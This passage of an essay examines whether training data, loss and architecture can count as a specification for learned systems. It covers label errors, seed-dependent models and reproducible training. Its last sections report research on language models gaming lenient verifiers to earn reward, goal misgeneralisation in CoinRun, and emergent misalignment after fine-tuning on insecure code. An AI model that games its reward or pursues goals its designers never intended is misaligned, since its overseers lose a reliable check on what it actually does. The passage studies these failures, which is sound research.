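Salay and Czarnecki also tried to measure the effect of lacking a specification. ISO 26262 lists 83 methods for developing software, including code inspection and tests based on requirements. It grades risk from A to D, with D the strictest, and for each grade it may recommend or highly recommend a method. Salay and Czarnecki judged which verification and testing methods would still apply if developers lacked either a specification or an interpretable implementation, which an engineer can read and follow.

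For each grade a, they calculated a score:

$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

Here C(m) is 1 if method m still applies and 0 if it doesn't. R(m,a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Suppose two methods are recommended for a grade and a third is highly recommended, but only the third still applies. The score is 2 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. The published figures are averages over the four grades.

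| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Developers without a specification lose about half of the testing methods and about half of the verification methods. Those who have a specification but can't read the implementation keep nearly all the testing methods, since most tests need only inputs and expected outputs. But they lose about three quarters of the verification methods, which include inspections and walk-throughs. On these figures, being unable to read a network rules out more verification methods than having no specification for it.

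The table has no row for a component that lacks both, although a neural network that recognises pedestrians does lack both. Taking away a second resource can't make more methods usable, so such a component could score no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. Salay and Czarnecki don't print their judgement of each method, which makes borderline cases hard to check. Their yes-or-no judgement also omits a category that Salay and colleagues had used in 2017, for methods that would work after some adaptation. The weights reflect how strongly the standard recommends a method, which may have little to do with how many faults the method finds.

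The first row shows what developers lose when they have no specification at all, but not whether a dataset could restore some of it. If reviewed training data can count as low-level requirements, as Banks and Ashmore propose, engineers might recover some of the lost methods.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states that learned modules have no specifications, and that unit tests, modular design and assume-guarantee reasoning depend on them. In assume-guarantee reasoning, one engineer might prove that an aircraft stays on the runway as long as the camera's estimate is within half a metre of the truth, while another shows that the estimate is that accurate. The first engineer needs the half-metre limit before starting, and can't get it from a set of labelled pictures.

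### The pedestrian dilemma

Spanfelner and colleagues argue that nobody can list every object a sensor might encounter, so engineers work from samples and generalise. One of their examples is a radar that mistakes drink cans or gully covers for cars. Salay and colleagues illustrate the same point with their own example, asking what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They go further and suggest that some functions may be "inherently unspecifiable".

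This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to approve such a system. If engineers could write the full rule for recognising pedestrians, they could program it without training. Salay and Czarnecki would formally require a team to ask, before using machine learning, whether an ordinary program could acceptably meet the safety requirement, and to write that program if it could. The two think engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and program it with suitable sensors, but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". Under this rule, developers may use learning only where they have no complete specification, and the lack of one is then the main objection to what they have built.

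Engineers can sometimes replace a requirement they can't specify with a stricter one they can. For example, a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this works for braking, but not when a car can't avoid hitting one of two objects and has to know which one is the person.

The other option is to stop requiring a complete specification. Salay and colleagues recommend this for perception, with written constraints wherever engineers can find them. They cite psychological evidence that rules capture human categories only partly, and that people also need examples. This supports Delseny and colleagues' view that labelled pictures can specify what words can't. It is probably the best argument for counting data as part of a specification, even though Salay and colleagues are critics of that idea. But people can learn a category from a few examples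 because they already share so much background with whoever chose them. A network lacks that background, and may generalize from the same pictures in a way no person would.

### When the label is wrong

Turner's test is to look at what people change when an artefact doesn't match its supposed specification. If the labels are the specification, developers should keep the label and repair the network. Audits of popular datasets let us judge how well that policy would work.

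In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller made the first systematic count of label errors across ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They used a trained model to flag unlikely labels in each dataset. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each example in a sample of them for the two largest datasets, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model flagged 5,440 of 50,000 labels and the workers rejected 2,916, about 6% of all labels. In 1,428 of those cases, most workers preferred the label the model suggested. In the others, they saw both objects, saw neither, or failed to agree.

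This method could find only errors that a model had flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the same ImageNet pictures in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these new labels to examine the 1,892 pictures on which 66 classifiers all disagreed with the original label. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% across the whole collection. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. For most of the pictures with a clear verdict, a developer who kept the original label and repaired the network would be pushing the network towards a mistake.

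A wrong label should be corrected, but a network's disagreement with a label isn't enough to justify changing it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines three models that answer questions about pictures. On 8.9% of the questions in a benchmark called MMStar, the models' usable answers all agreed with each other and contradicted the label. But when two of the models both missed the labelled answer, they chose the same alternative in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. The models may share the same mistakes, so a person still has to check the label against the picture.

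Answer keys in physics have the same problem. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 152 questions from three problem sets on which graders had marked every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. The physicists blamed the model in four cases and the question, the answer key or the grading in the other 148. They had to rely on their own knowledge of physics because the answer key might be wrong.

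Looking harder at a picture doesn't always settle how to label it either. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a well-known set of driving pictures, and found at least 18% of them missing or inaccurate. First they had to decide what counted as a pedestrian. They asked eleven people whether each figure was a real human and eleven what the figure was doing, then multiplied the probability of "human" by the probability of "standing or walking". By this rule, someone sitting in a wheelchair would probably not count as a pedestrian. (KITTI has a separate class for people who are sitting.) A car maker might well want a different rule, and nothing in the pictures shows which rule to use.

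The number of errors depends heavily on such rules. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled every visible object in KITTI's seven classes and found missing objects equal to 57.4% of the original number of labels. The figure fell to 2.4% when they counted only objects at least 40 pixels high that the annotators were at least 80% sure of. Some of the missing objects were in areas that the original labellers had deliberately marked "don't care". Leaving out a small figure in the distance is an error only if the labels were supposed to include it. Volkov and colleagues had to revise the definitions of ImageNet's classes, and found that problems with the definitions came to light only as people labelled. Guo compared two separate relabelling projects and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the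 pictures.

Defenders of data can reasonably reply that engineers correct written requirements too, and that correcting HLR-12 doesn't mean it was never a specification. Turner's account leaves room for such revisions. But requirements and labels are usually corrected for different reasons. The 500 feet in HLR-12 may be a bad choice, but it can't be false, because it sets a requirement rather than describing a fact. A "pedestrian" label usually describes what is in a picture, so the picture can show that the label is false. In unclear cases, such as the wheelchair, the labeller has to decide what counts, and consistent decisions have to come from the labelling instructions. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* proposes a standard form for these instructions, including a card for negotiating them and a template for describing scenarios. If a label conflicts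 with the instructions, the label is the one to change, so the instructions are closer to being the specification.

These error rates come from research datasets, and a careful safety project could do better. Northcutt and colleagues found that only 0.15% of labels were wrong in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and that datasets generally had fewer errors where people had taken more care. However, Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, observes that benchmark labels effectively freeze on release and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included. Developers who then train or choose models to match these labels are treating them as a specification, mostly because nobody has gone back to check them.

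### Can engineers write requirements for data?

If much of the specifying happens in instructions and data requirements, it matters whether engineers know how to write them. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people. Eight worked at five companies in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industry experience. The researchers identified 17 challenges in six groups. Eight concern training data, and several others concern runtime monitors, programs that watch a learned component while it operates.

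Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for when it was complete. One described a requirement that pictures contain a road, which did not specify what sort. Another wanted to know how much of the data "should be in darkness", how much in rain and how much in snow. Four said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and the researchers suggest that teams may be following undocumented habits. Five found little help in the safety standards their companies used. An interviewee complained that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but none for software.

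Another challenge is that the operational design domain depends on the available data. Safety engineers expect a team to decide where the system must work and then collect data to match. If a team instead starts with the recordings it has and declares that the system is for similar conditions, the resulting document describes the data, though it may look just like a specification.

The sample is small, and Heyn and colleagues had to rely on contacts at the companies to suggest interviewees, so the study can't show how common these problems are. They still regard specifying training data as a way to specify what the system finally does, and they recommend selecting the data more systematically. A table of driving conditions like Kuwajima and colleagues' would answer the question about darkness, but somebody would first have to choose the percentages.

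### Written requirements can be wrong too

Critics sometimes compare datasets with an ideal specification that real projects don't have. Spanfelner and colleagues describe an airbag case that came before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009. The designers had treated acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction as the sign of an accident. A car hit a pothole hard enough to fire the airbag, which led to an accident. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, the rule was too simple, though the specification was complete and no implementation error was to blame.

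A set of recordings that included potholes labeled "no accident" might have served the driver better than this rule. The case also shows that a complete specification can give a wrong answer, so defenders are right that errors and omissions alone don't disqualify a dataset.

The airbag rule did cover the pothole, though, and specified the wrong result, whereas a dataset without potholes doesn't specify any result for them. Anyone reading the airbag rule can work out which other jolts would set off the airbag, even before there is a car to test. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that engineers can estimate the effects of an oversimplified rule in this way, but that they can't do so in advance, even in theory, for a rule completed from samples. Engineers can still test the finished network on potholes, but only if somebody thinks to include them in the tests.

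## Do the loss, the data and the architecture determine which network training returns?

The loss, the data and the architecture usually don't determine which network training returns. Many functions can fit the same labels, and the starting weights or the order of the examples may determine which one the developer gets.

### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose developers train the gear warning on recorded flights instead of programming it. Its four yes-or-no inputs are whether the aircraft is low, whether it is slow, whether the gear is unlocked and whether the flaps are up, which makes 16 possible cases. Pilots avoid flying slowly with the flaps up, so the recordings include none of the four cases with both, and the developers have labels for only the other 12. A function that agrees with every label can give either answer in each of the four missing cases, so 2⁴ = 16 functions have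 zero loss.

One of the 16 follows HLR-12. Another gives no warning when the flaps are up, like the line the programmer copied from an older aircraft. The two differ only when the aircraft is low and slow with its gear unlocked and its flaps up, and no recording covers that case.

The architecture can rule out some of the 16 functions. A single artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and warns if the total passes a threshold, can represent only six of them, including both HLR-12 and the muting rule. A larger network can represent all 16.

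The number of functions that fit the training labels grows very fast with the number of inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on rules with seven yes-or-no inputs. The networks saw labels for 64 of the 128 possible cases. That left 2⁶⁴ functions that fit every label, or about 18 billion billion.

In photographs, the missing cases are often combinations of features. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues always varied together. For example, every square might be red and every triangle blue. A network that used only colour and one that used only shape would both have zero loss on such a set. They would classify a blue square differently, but the set contains none. The railway pictures in which red signals always appear at dusk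 have the same defect.

A model with two weights shows how training picks one of the possible networks. Its output is w₁ times the colour cue plus w₂ times the shape cue. In the only training example, both cues equal 1 and the label is 2, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero for any two weights that add up to 2. Because both cues equal 1, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 1), and weights that start at (1, −1) end at (2, 0). On a new input with only the colour cue, the first model returns 1 and the second returns 2. The two models have the same loss, data, architecture and algorithm, and differ only in their starting weights, which in practice are set by a random seed.

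In general, write $\mathcal{F}$ for the functions an architecture can represent. The loss L and a small tolerance ε then pick out a set:

$$\mathcal{F}^{*}=\{\,f\in\mathcal{F} : L(f)\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Training returns one member of this set, and which one depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and the seed.

A restrictive enough architecture could leave only one network that fits the training data, but the usual architectures can fit even arbitrary labels, so they rule out very little. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of a standard set of pictures with random ones. Networks still fitted them perfectly, with no change to the training settings. They were wrong on 90% of new pictures, the same error rate as guessing among ten classes.

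### Networks that differ only in their seeds

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether an ordinary test set eliminates the unwanted functions. They trained the same system many times, confirmed that the resulting models had similar test scores, and then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that have similar test scores but behave differently on other inputs.

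| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test | Result of the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| The same task, with a larger network (BiT) | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pictures with very low contrast | 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
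| Detecting eye disease in retinal photographs | 10 | Scores close together | A type of camera absent from training | Scores further apart than on the ordinary test |
| Recognising skin conditions | 10 | Scores close together | Separate scores for each skin type | Some evidence of systematic differences for one skin type |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Sentences pairing jobs with "a man" or "a woman" | Correlation with the real share of women in each job 0.3 to 0.7 |
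| Predicting kidney injury from hospital records | 15 | 34.6 to 36.6 on a combined accuracy measure | Records with shifted times and fewer laboratory tests | Lower scores, further apart |

Most of these models differed only in their seeds, but the BiT networks also used three methods of drawing their starting weights, and the kidney models used three kinds of network unit.

The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. The skin result could easily be chance, since D'Amour and colleagues looked at several skin types and only one stood out. Every ResNet-50 did poorly on pixelated pictures, and the fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% is much larger than the differences between seeds. The sentence ratings are stronger evidence, because some models relied heavily on gender stereotypes and others much less, despite nearly the same scores on the ordinary test.

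Models with equal scores can also disagree about ordinary inputs. The ResNet-50 networks had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test pictures, but two of them gave different answers for 16% of those pictures on average. They disagreed on 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of objects in unfamiliar settings.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a case in language. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, further on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 were between 83.6% and 84.8% correct on the ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on many questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".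 A copy that said yes whenever two sentences shared the same words would get all of these wrong. The copies ranged from 0% to 66.2% correct.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the successful versions in a different low-loss region of weight space from the versions that rely on shared words. But even the best of the 100 versions was not good, since guessing would score 50% on these questions. A developer could not have got reliable answers about who visited whom by choosing the best seed.

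Seeds don't explain every failure of this kind. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. There the data favoured the wrong function instead of leaving the choice open, because ignoring the ink would have lowered the network's test score. Retraining with another seed would therefore probably produce the same fault.

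More recent systems show the same effect. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser with six different seeds. On recordings similar to the training data, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on the first recordings had the highest. In a separate comparison, the seed explained 85% of the variation in one measure of how unequally the recogniser treated ethnic groups, while a deliberate change to the audio compression explained 8%. For age and gender, compression explained more of the variation than the seed did.

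All six versions started from identical weights, so the seed could affect them only through the order of the recordings and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Most of the variation remained with dropout turned off, so the order of the recordings is the most likely cause. It is hard to regard that order as a requirement. Training on more than twice as much speech, with more variety, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, which supports Salay and Czarnecki's advice to enrich datasets.

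Statisticians call a collection of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, and call the models' disagreement about individual cases predictive multiplicity. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, point out that this disagreement undermines trust when a decision matters to somebody. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models of similar accuracy disagreed on up to about half of the cases in some experiments. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) finds that developers can get a good estimate of the disagreement from a small number of models if they vary the data as well as the training.

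Haghighat and colleagues also propose ways to reduce the disagreement, such as correcting outliers and using a validation set to repair predictions in regions where the models conflict. This would make decisions less arbitrary, but the repaired models could still agree on a wrong answer for a case unlike anything in the validation set.

D'Amour and colleagues propose adding criteria for choosing among the models that fit. They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. Infections grow at 0.25 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 days and when β = 0.35 and D = 10 days. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 36%. More early case counts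 wouldn't distinguish the two, but studying how long patients stay infectious would.

For a network, the extra criterion might be that predictions of kidney injury must not depend on the time of day. D'Amour and colleagues trained a version without the time stamps and found that its ordinary test score was just as good. Such criteria may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but someone has to write each one. Success on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of success on another.

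### Preferences built into training

Many functions fit the training data, but training favours some of them over others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ fitting functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiment would do no better than chance on the 64 unlabelled cases. Real networks did much better when the target rule was simple.

To measure it, Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each set of weights produced. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function f had roughly this upper limit:

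$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

K(f) measures a function's complexity by how much a computer can compress its list of 128 outputs, and a and b are constants. When the researchers drew the starting weights from a wider range, which weakens the bias, the trained networks made many more errors on simple targets. Networks started from either range did badly on very complicated targets. So the bias helps when the target function is simple, and its strength can change with the range of starting weights, which developers might choose just to make training run smoothly.

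This is a serious reply to the critics, because the recipe as a whole excludes nearly all the functions that fit the labels. Some results from language models also support this. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next word. The larger models' predictions became more alike late in training, but the smaller models' did not. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, describes language modelling as largely stable, with some exceptions.

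A standard test would have caught one exception. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight runs of an ordinary recipe ended with clearly worse predictions than the other five. Rare words are a harder problem. Fehlauer and colleagues found less agreement on rare words than on common ones, and less on content words than on grammatical words such as "the". This matters because a safety requirement may well concern something rare. A larger model doesn't guarantee agreement either. When Ginjala and colleagues used a speech model with four times as many parameters, three seeds were 0.06 points apart on familiar recordings and 2.66 points apart on Common Voice.

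Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that the data had determined the result. Scimeca and colleagues trained three architectures on their paired cues, with ten sets of starting weights each, and colour was by far the strongest influence in every architecture. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender or age. The training sets supported the other cues equally well, so the consistency came from the training method. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that it comes from simplicity, because many more settings of the weights produce a function that uses a simple cue. (When a system trained on rewards pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.)

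Such a preference might count as an unwritten part of the specification, since written requirements also depend on unwritten conventions. HLR-12, for example, doesn't define "below", but it is still accepted as a requirement. In the gear-warning example, a learner that preferred simpler rules would correctly return HLR-12, which has three conditions, rather than the muting rule, which adds a fourth.

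But if the customer had wanted the warning muted when the flaps are up, the 12 labels would be the same and the learner would still return HLR-12, which would now be wrong. The customer's wish doesn't change the recipe because it concerns a case the recipe doesn't cover. A customer and a developer who disagree about "below" can appeal to ordinary English. If they disagree about the flaps, they could predict the network's likely behavior from how gradient descent usually works, but that wouldn't settle whether the warning should be muted.

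Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give further reasons for caution. They call the bias implicit because nobody designed the learning algorithms to have it. Classical learning theory has theorems connecting simplicity with success on new data, but these concern the whole class of functions a learner can return, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of one trained model. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the problem sound like a familiar rule of good method.

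They add that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. If the aircraft had a single sensor signal for "slow with the flaps down", the muting rule would need only three conditions (that signal, low and unlocked), while HLR-12 would need an extra clause for slow flight with the flaps up. The muting rule would then be simpler, though the aircraft and the 12 labelled cases were unchanged.

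Turner's test also counts against treating the bias as a specification. Developers who discover that a network classifies faces by skin colour are likely to change the data or the training rather than defend the network because it followed the bias. They treat the bias as a description of what training tends to do. It could become a specification if someone wrote down a definition of simplicity and rejected networks that failed to meet it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that practitioners could start to design for such a bias. But developers would still need a reason to think that the simplest function was the one their application required.

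### Exact copies

A defender could avoid all this variation by including the seed in the recipe and fixing everything else. This is difficult because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine these in a different order each time.

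*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers who control the seeds and use the right software settings can make training repeatable on one platform and one software release. They generally can't count on identical results with other hardware or software versions.

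With enough care, a training run can be repeated exactly. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) confirmed that every weight matched across repeated training runs of medical networks on the same hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier language model, as deterministic from end to end.

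Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and made training reproducible across different kinds of hardware. They fixed the order in which numbers are added and training documents are used, and derived all random numbers from the seed 42. They then trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone can rerun one training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result is identical to the published one. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so the team proposes that many volunteers each check some of the steps.

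Aviation regulators have their own objectives for reproducible and stable training. An exact recipe is useful because it lets an auditor detect undisclosed data or a tampered weight. In that sense it is a specification of production, since an auditor can use it to judge whether a network's weights are the ones the developers promised.

The recipe gives no standard for judging what the weights do. If McCoy and colleagues had fixed a seed in advance, they could have exactly reproduced either a model that gets every question about the doctor and the lawyer wrong or one that gets most of them right. To prefer the second, a developer needs the requirement that swapping subject and object can change the meaning, which the recipe doesn't include.

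Donaghy and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their own software. During an earlier run, the gradients grew slowly for no obvious reason. A piece of code was returning zero for some of the gradients that gradient descent needs. A replay using the same code would have returned the same zeros and passed the comparison. The team could recognise the zeros as an error because the mathematics of gradient descent defines the correct values independently of the code.

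## Does a trained system do what its objective rewards?

An exact training recipe doesn't establish whether a network behaves well, but its objective ranks some outputs above others. If the objective is a specification, a trained system should be able to violate it. Violating a loss requires a threshold, because an average loss of 0.17 is neither right nor wrong by itself. Rewards are often easier to judge. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Some systems trained this way get high rewards by doing something nobody wanted. Others get high rewards in training but pursue something else when conditions change.

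### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018 Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three things that the specification of a learned system might mean. The ideal specification is what the designers want, whether or not they have written it down. The design specification is what they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes what the system does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) summarises the three as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. For the gear warning, the ideal specification would be that the crew has time to lower the wheels, the design specification would be HLR-12, and the revealed specification would be whatever rule an observer would infer from the warnings.

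Engineers already use "design specification" for a statement of what each part is for, so "written objective" is a clearer name for DeepMind's version.

In specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking, a system scores well on a written objective that doesn't capture what was intended. This is a problem of validation, because the written objective is wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also discusses reward hacking under specification and validation. In goal misgeneralisation, the written objective is right on every training case, but the system competently pursues something else in new cases. This looks like a problem for verification, which compares a product with its requirements, but a comparison on the training cases would find nothing wrong.

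### A reward that misses the intent

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, produced specification gaming in a controlled experiment with puzzles about trains. A language model reads descriptions of trains and their directions, and must write a rule that explains the directions. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east. But "train 0 goes east" also fits both examples, and a verifier (the program that awards the reward) that checks only the directions will accept it. A stricter verifier renames the trains before checking. The rule about red cars still works, but the other answer fails because no train is named train 0 anymore.

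Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model for about 500 steps each, one with a lenient verifier and one with a strict verifier, and kept everything else the same. With the lenient verifier, the model's scores under the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart, where the maximum reward was 10. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one fairly small model and one kind of puzzle, but it is good evidence that the lenient verifier caused the shortcut.

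Some released models take the same shortcut. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano took it 368 times and the larger GPT-5 took it 4 times. Olmo-3 32B never did, but a version with more reinforcement learning took it 13 times. The shortcut never appeared in GPT-4o or the other models that, as far as Helff and colleagues know, were not trained against verifiers.

The puzzle's instructions required a rule that captures the underlying pattern, so a list of trains violated them but still earned the reward. The stricter verifier corrects the reward without changing the instructions. By Turner's test, the instructions are therefore the specification, and the reward is an imperfect check of whether an answer meets it.

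A defender can reply that the lenient reward was a specification, just a bad one, like the airbag rule that set off the airbag when the car hit a pothole. I think this reply is correct but incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with commercial contracts, which omit some terms partly because they are costly to think of and draft, and calls misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Expectation Alignment* (2024) formally defines a reward function as misspecified if at least one of the best-scoring ways to behave leaves some human expectation unmet. It also shows that in some settings no single reward function can meet every expectation.

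### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The classic example of goal misgeneralisation arose with a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and dodges monsters and obstacles, and the only way to earn points is to reach a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the network learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network generally steered the player past it to the end of the level.

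Success rates alone can hide a mismatch between what a system does and what its objective rewards. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the network got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline player, which got it in 55.50%. A player that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible barely changed the network's score. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the network's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

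It is harder to tell what the network had learned instead. The network might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply running right. When Langosco and colleagues let players pass through the wall, the network kept running through it each of the 114 times it got there. But the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The two parts therefore suggest different goals, and neither is the coin. The revealed specification is a description by Turner's test, since researchers revise it whenever a new experiment contradicts it.

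In training, the intended behaviour and the learned one earned the same reward. Write R for the reward, π for a way of playing and ℓ for a level:

$$R(\pi_{\text{right}},\ell)=R(\pi_{\text{coin}},\ell)=10\quad\text{for every training level }\ell$$

A developer who checked the network against its objective on all the training levels would have found no violation. This is a more serious problem than gaming of the objective for those who defend the view that the objective and dataset specify the system, because the training levels did not determine what the network should do when the coin was in the middle of a level.

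The reward rule itself covers the new levels. Anyone can apply "10 points for the coin" to a level the network has never seen, and the network fails by that rule when it runs past the coin. In this respect the rule is like HLR-12 and better than a set of labelled pictures, because the loss on a new picture is undefined until somebody labels it. But if the rule is the specification, the defenders no longer need to include the training levels or the architecture in it.

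Shah and colleagues say CoinRun-style failures happen even though the specification is correct, and by "specification" they mean the feedback. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also includes the training environment and the learning algorithm, so by its definition the coin's fixed position was a mistake in the specification. This broader definition is closer to the claim that loss, data and architecture together are the specification. But the network fully satisfied that combined specification, so its behavior was a failure only relative to the reward rule alone or to what the designers wanted.

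Sometimes even the reward rule doesn't determine which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the network was meant to collect lines. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so nothing in training could show which one the network was meant to pursue.

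Observers also cannot always tell from a system's behaviour whether it has misgeneralised its goal or learned from faulty feedback. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralisation, since training may have included few harmful questions. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case faulty feedback would have produced the same behaviour.

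### What a dataset teaches

Two findings about fine-tuned language models suggest that it is much harder to predict a system's behavior from a dataset than from a written requirement. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which models were fine-tuned on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The user had not asked for flawed code, and the answers included no warning. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. A reviewer of the training data would surely have noticed the bad code, but would have had little reason to predict this behavior.

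One control dataset paired the same requests with secure code and did not cause the effect. Another kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on that dataset did not show the effect on the original tests either, so the effect depended on the requests as well as the answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They also tested 12 open models with two random seeds each. Only two models showed the effect with both seeds, the larger of which has 671 billion parameters, and three others showed it with one seed. Asked to complete the sentence "If someone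 betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the harmful behavior usually started late in training. By stopping training early, they avoided it and kept an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the coding task. The number of training steps therefore helps determine whether a dataset of faulty programs produces a model that threatens people.

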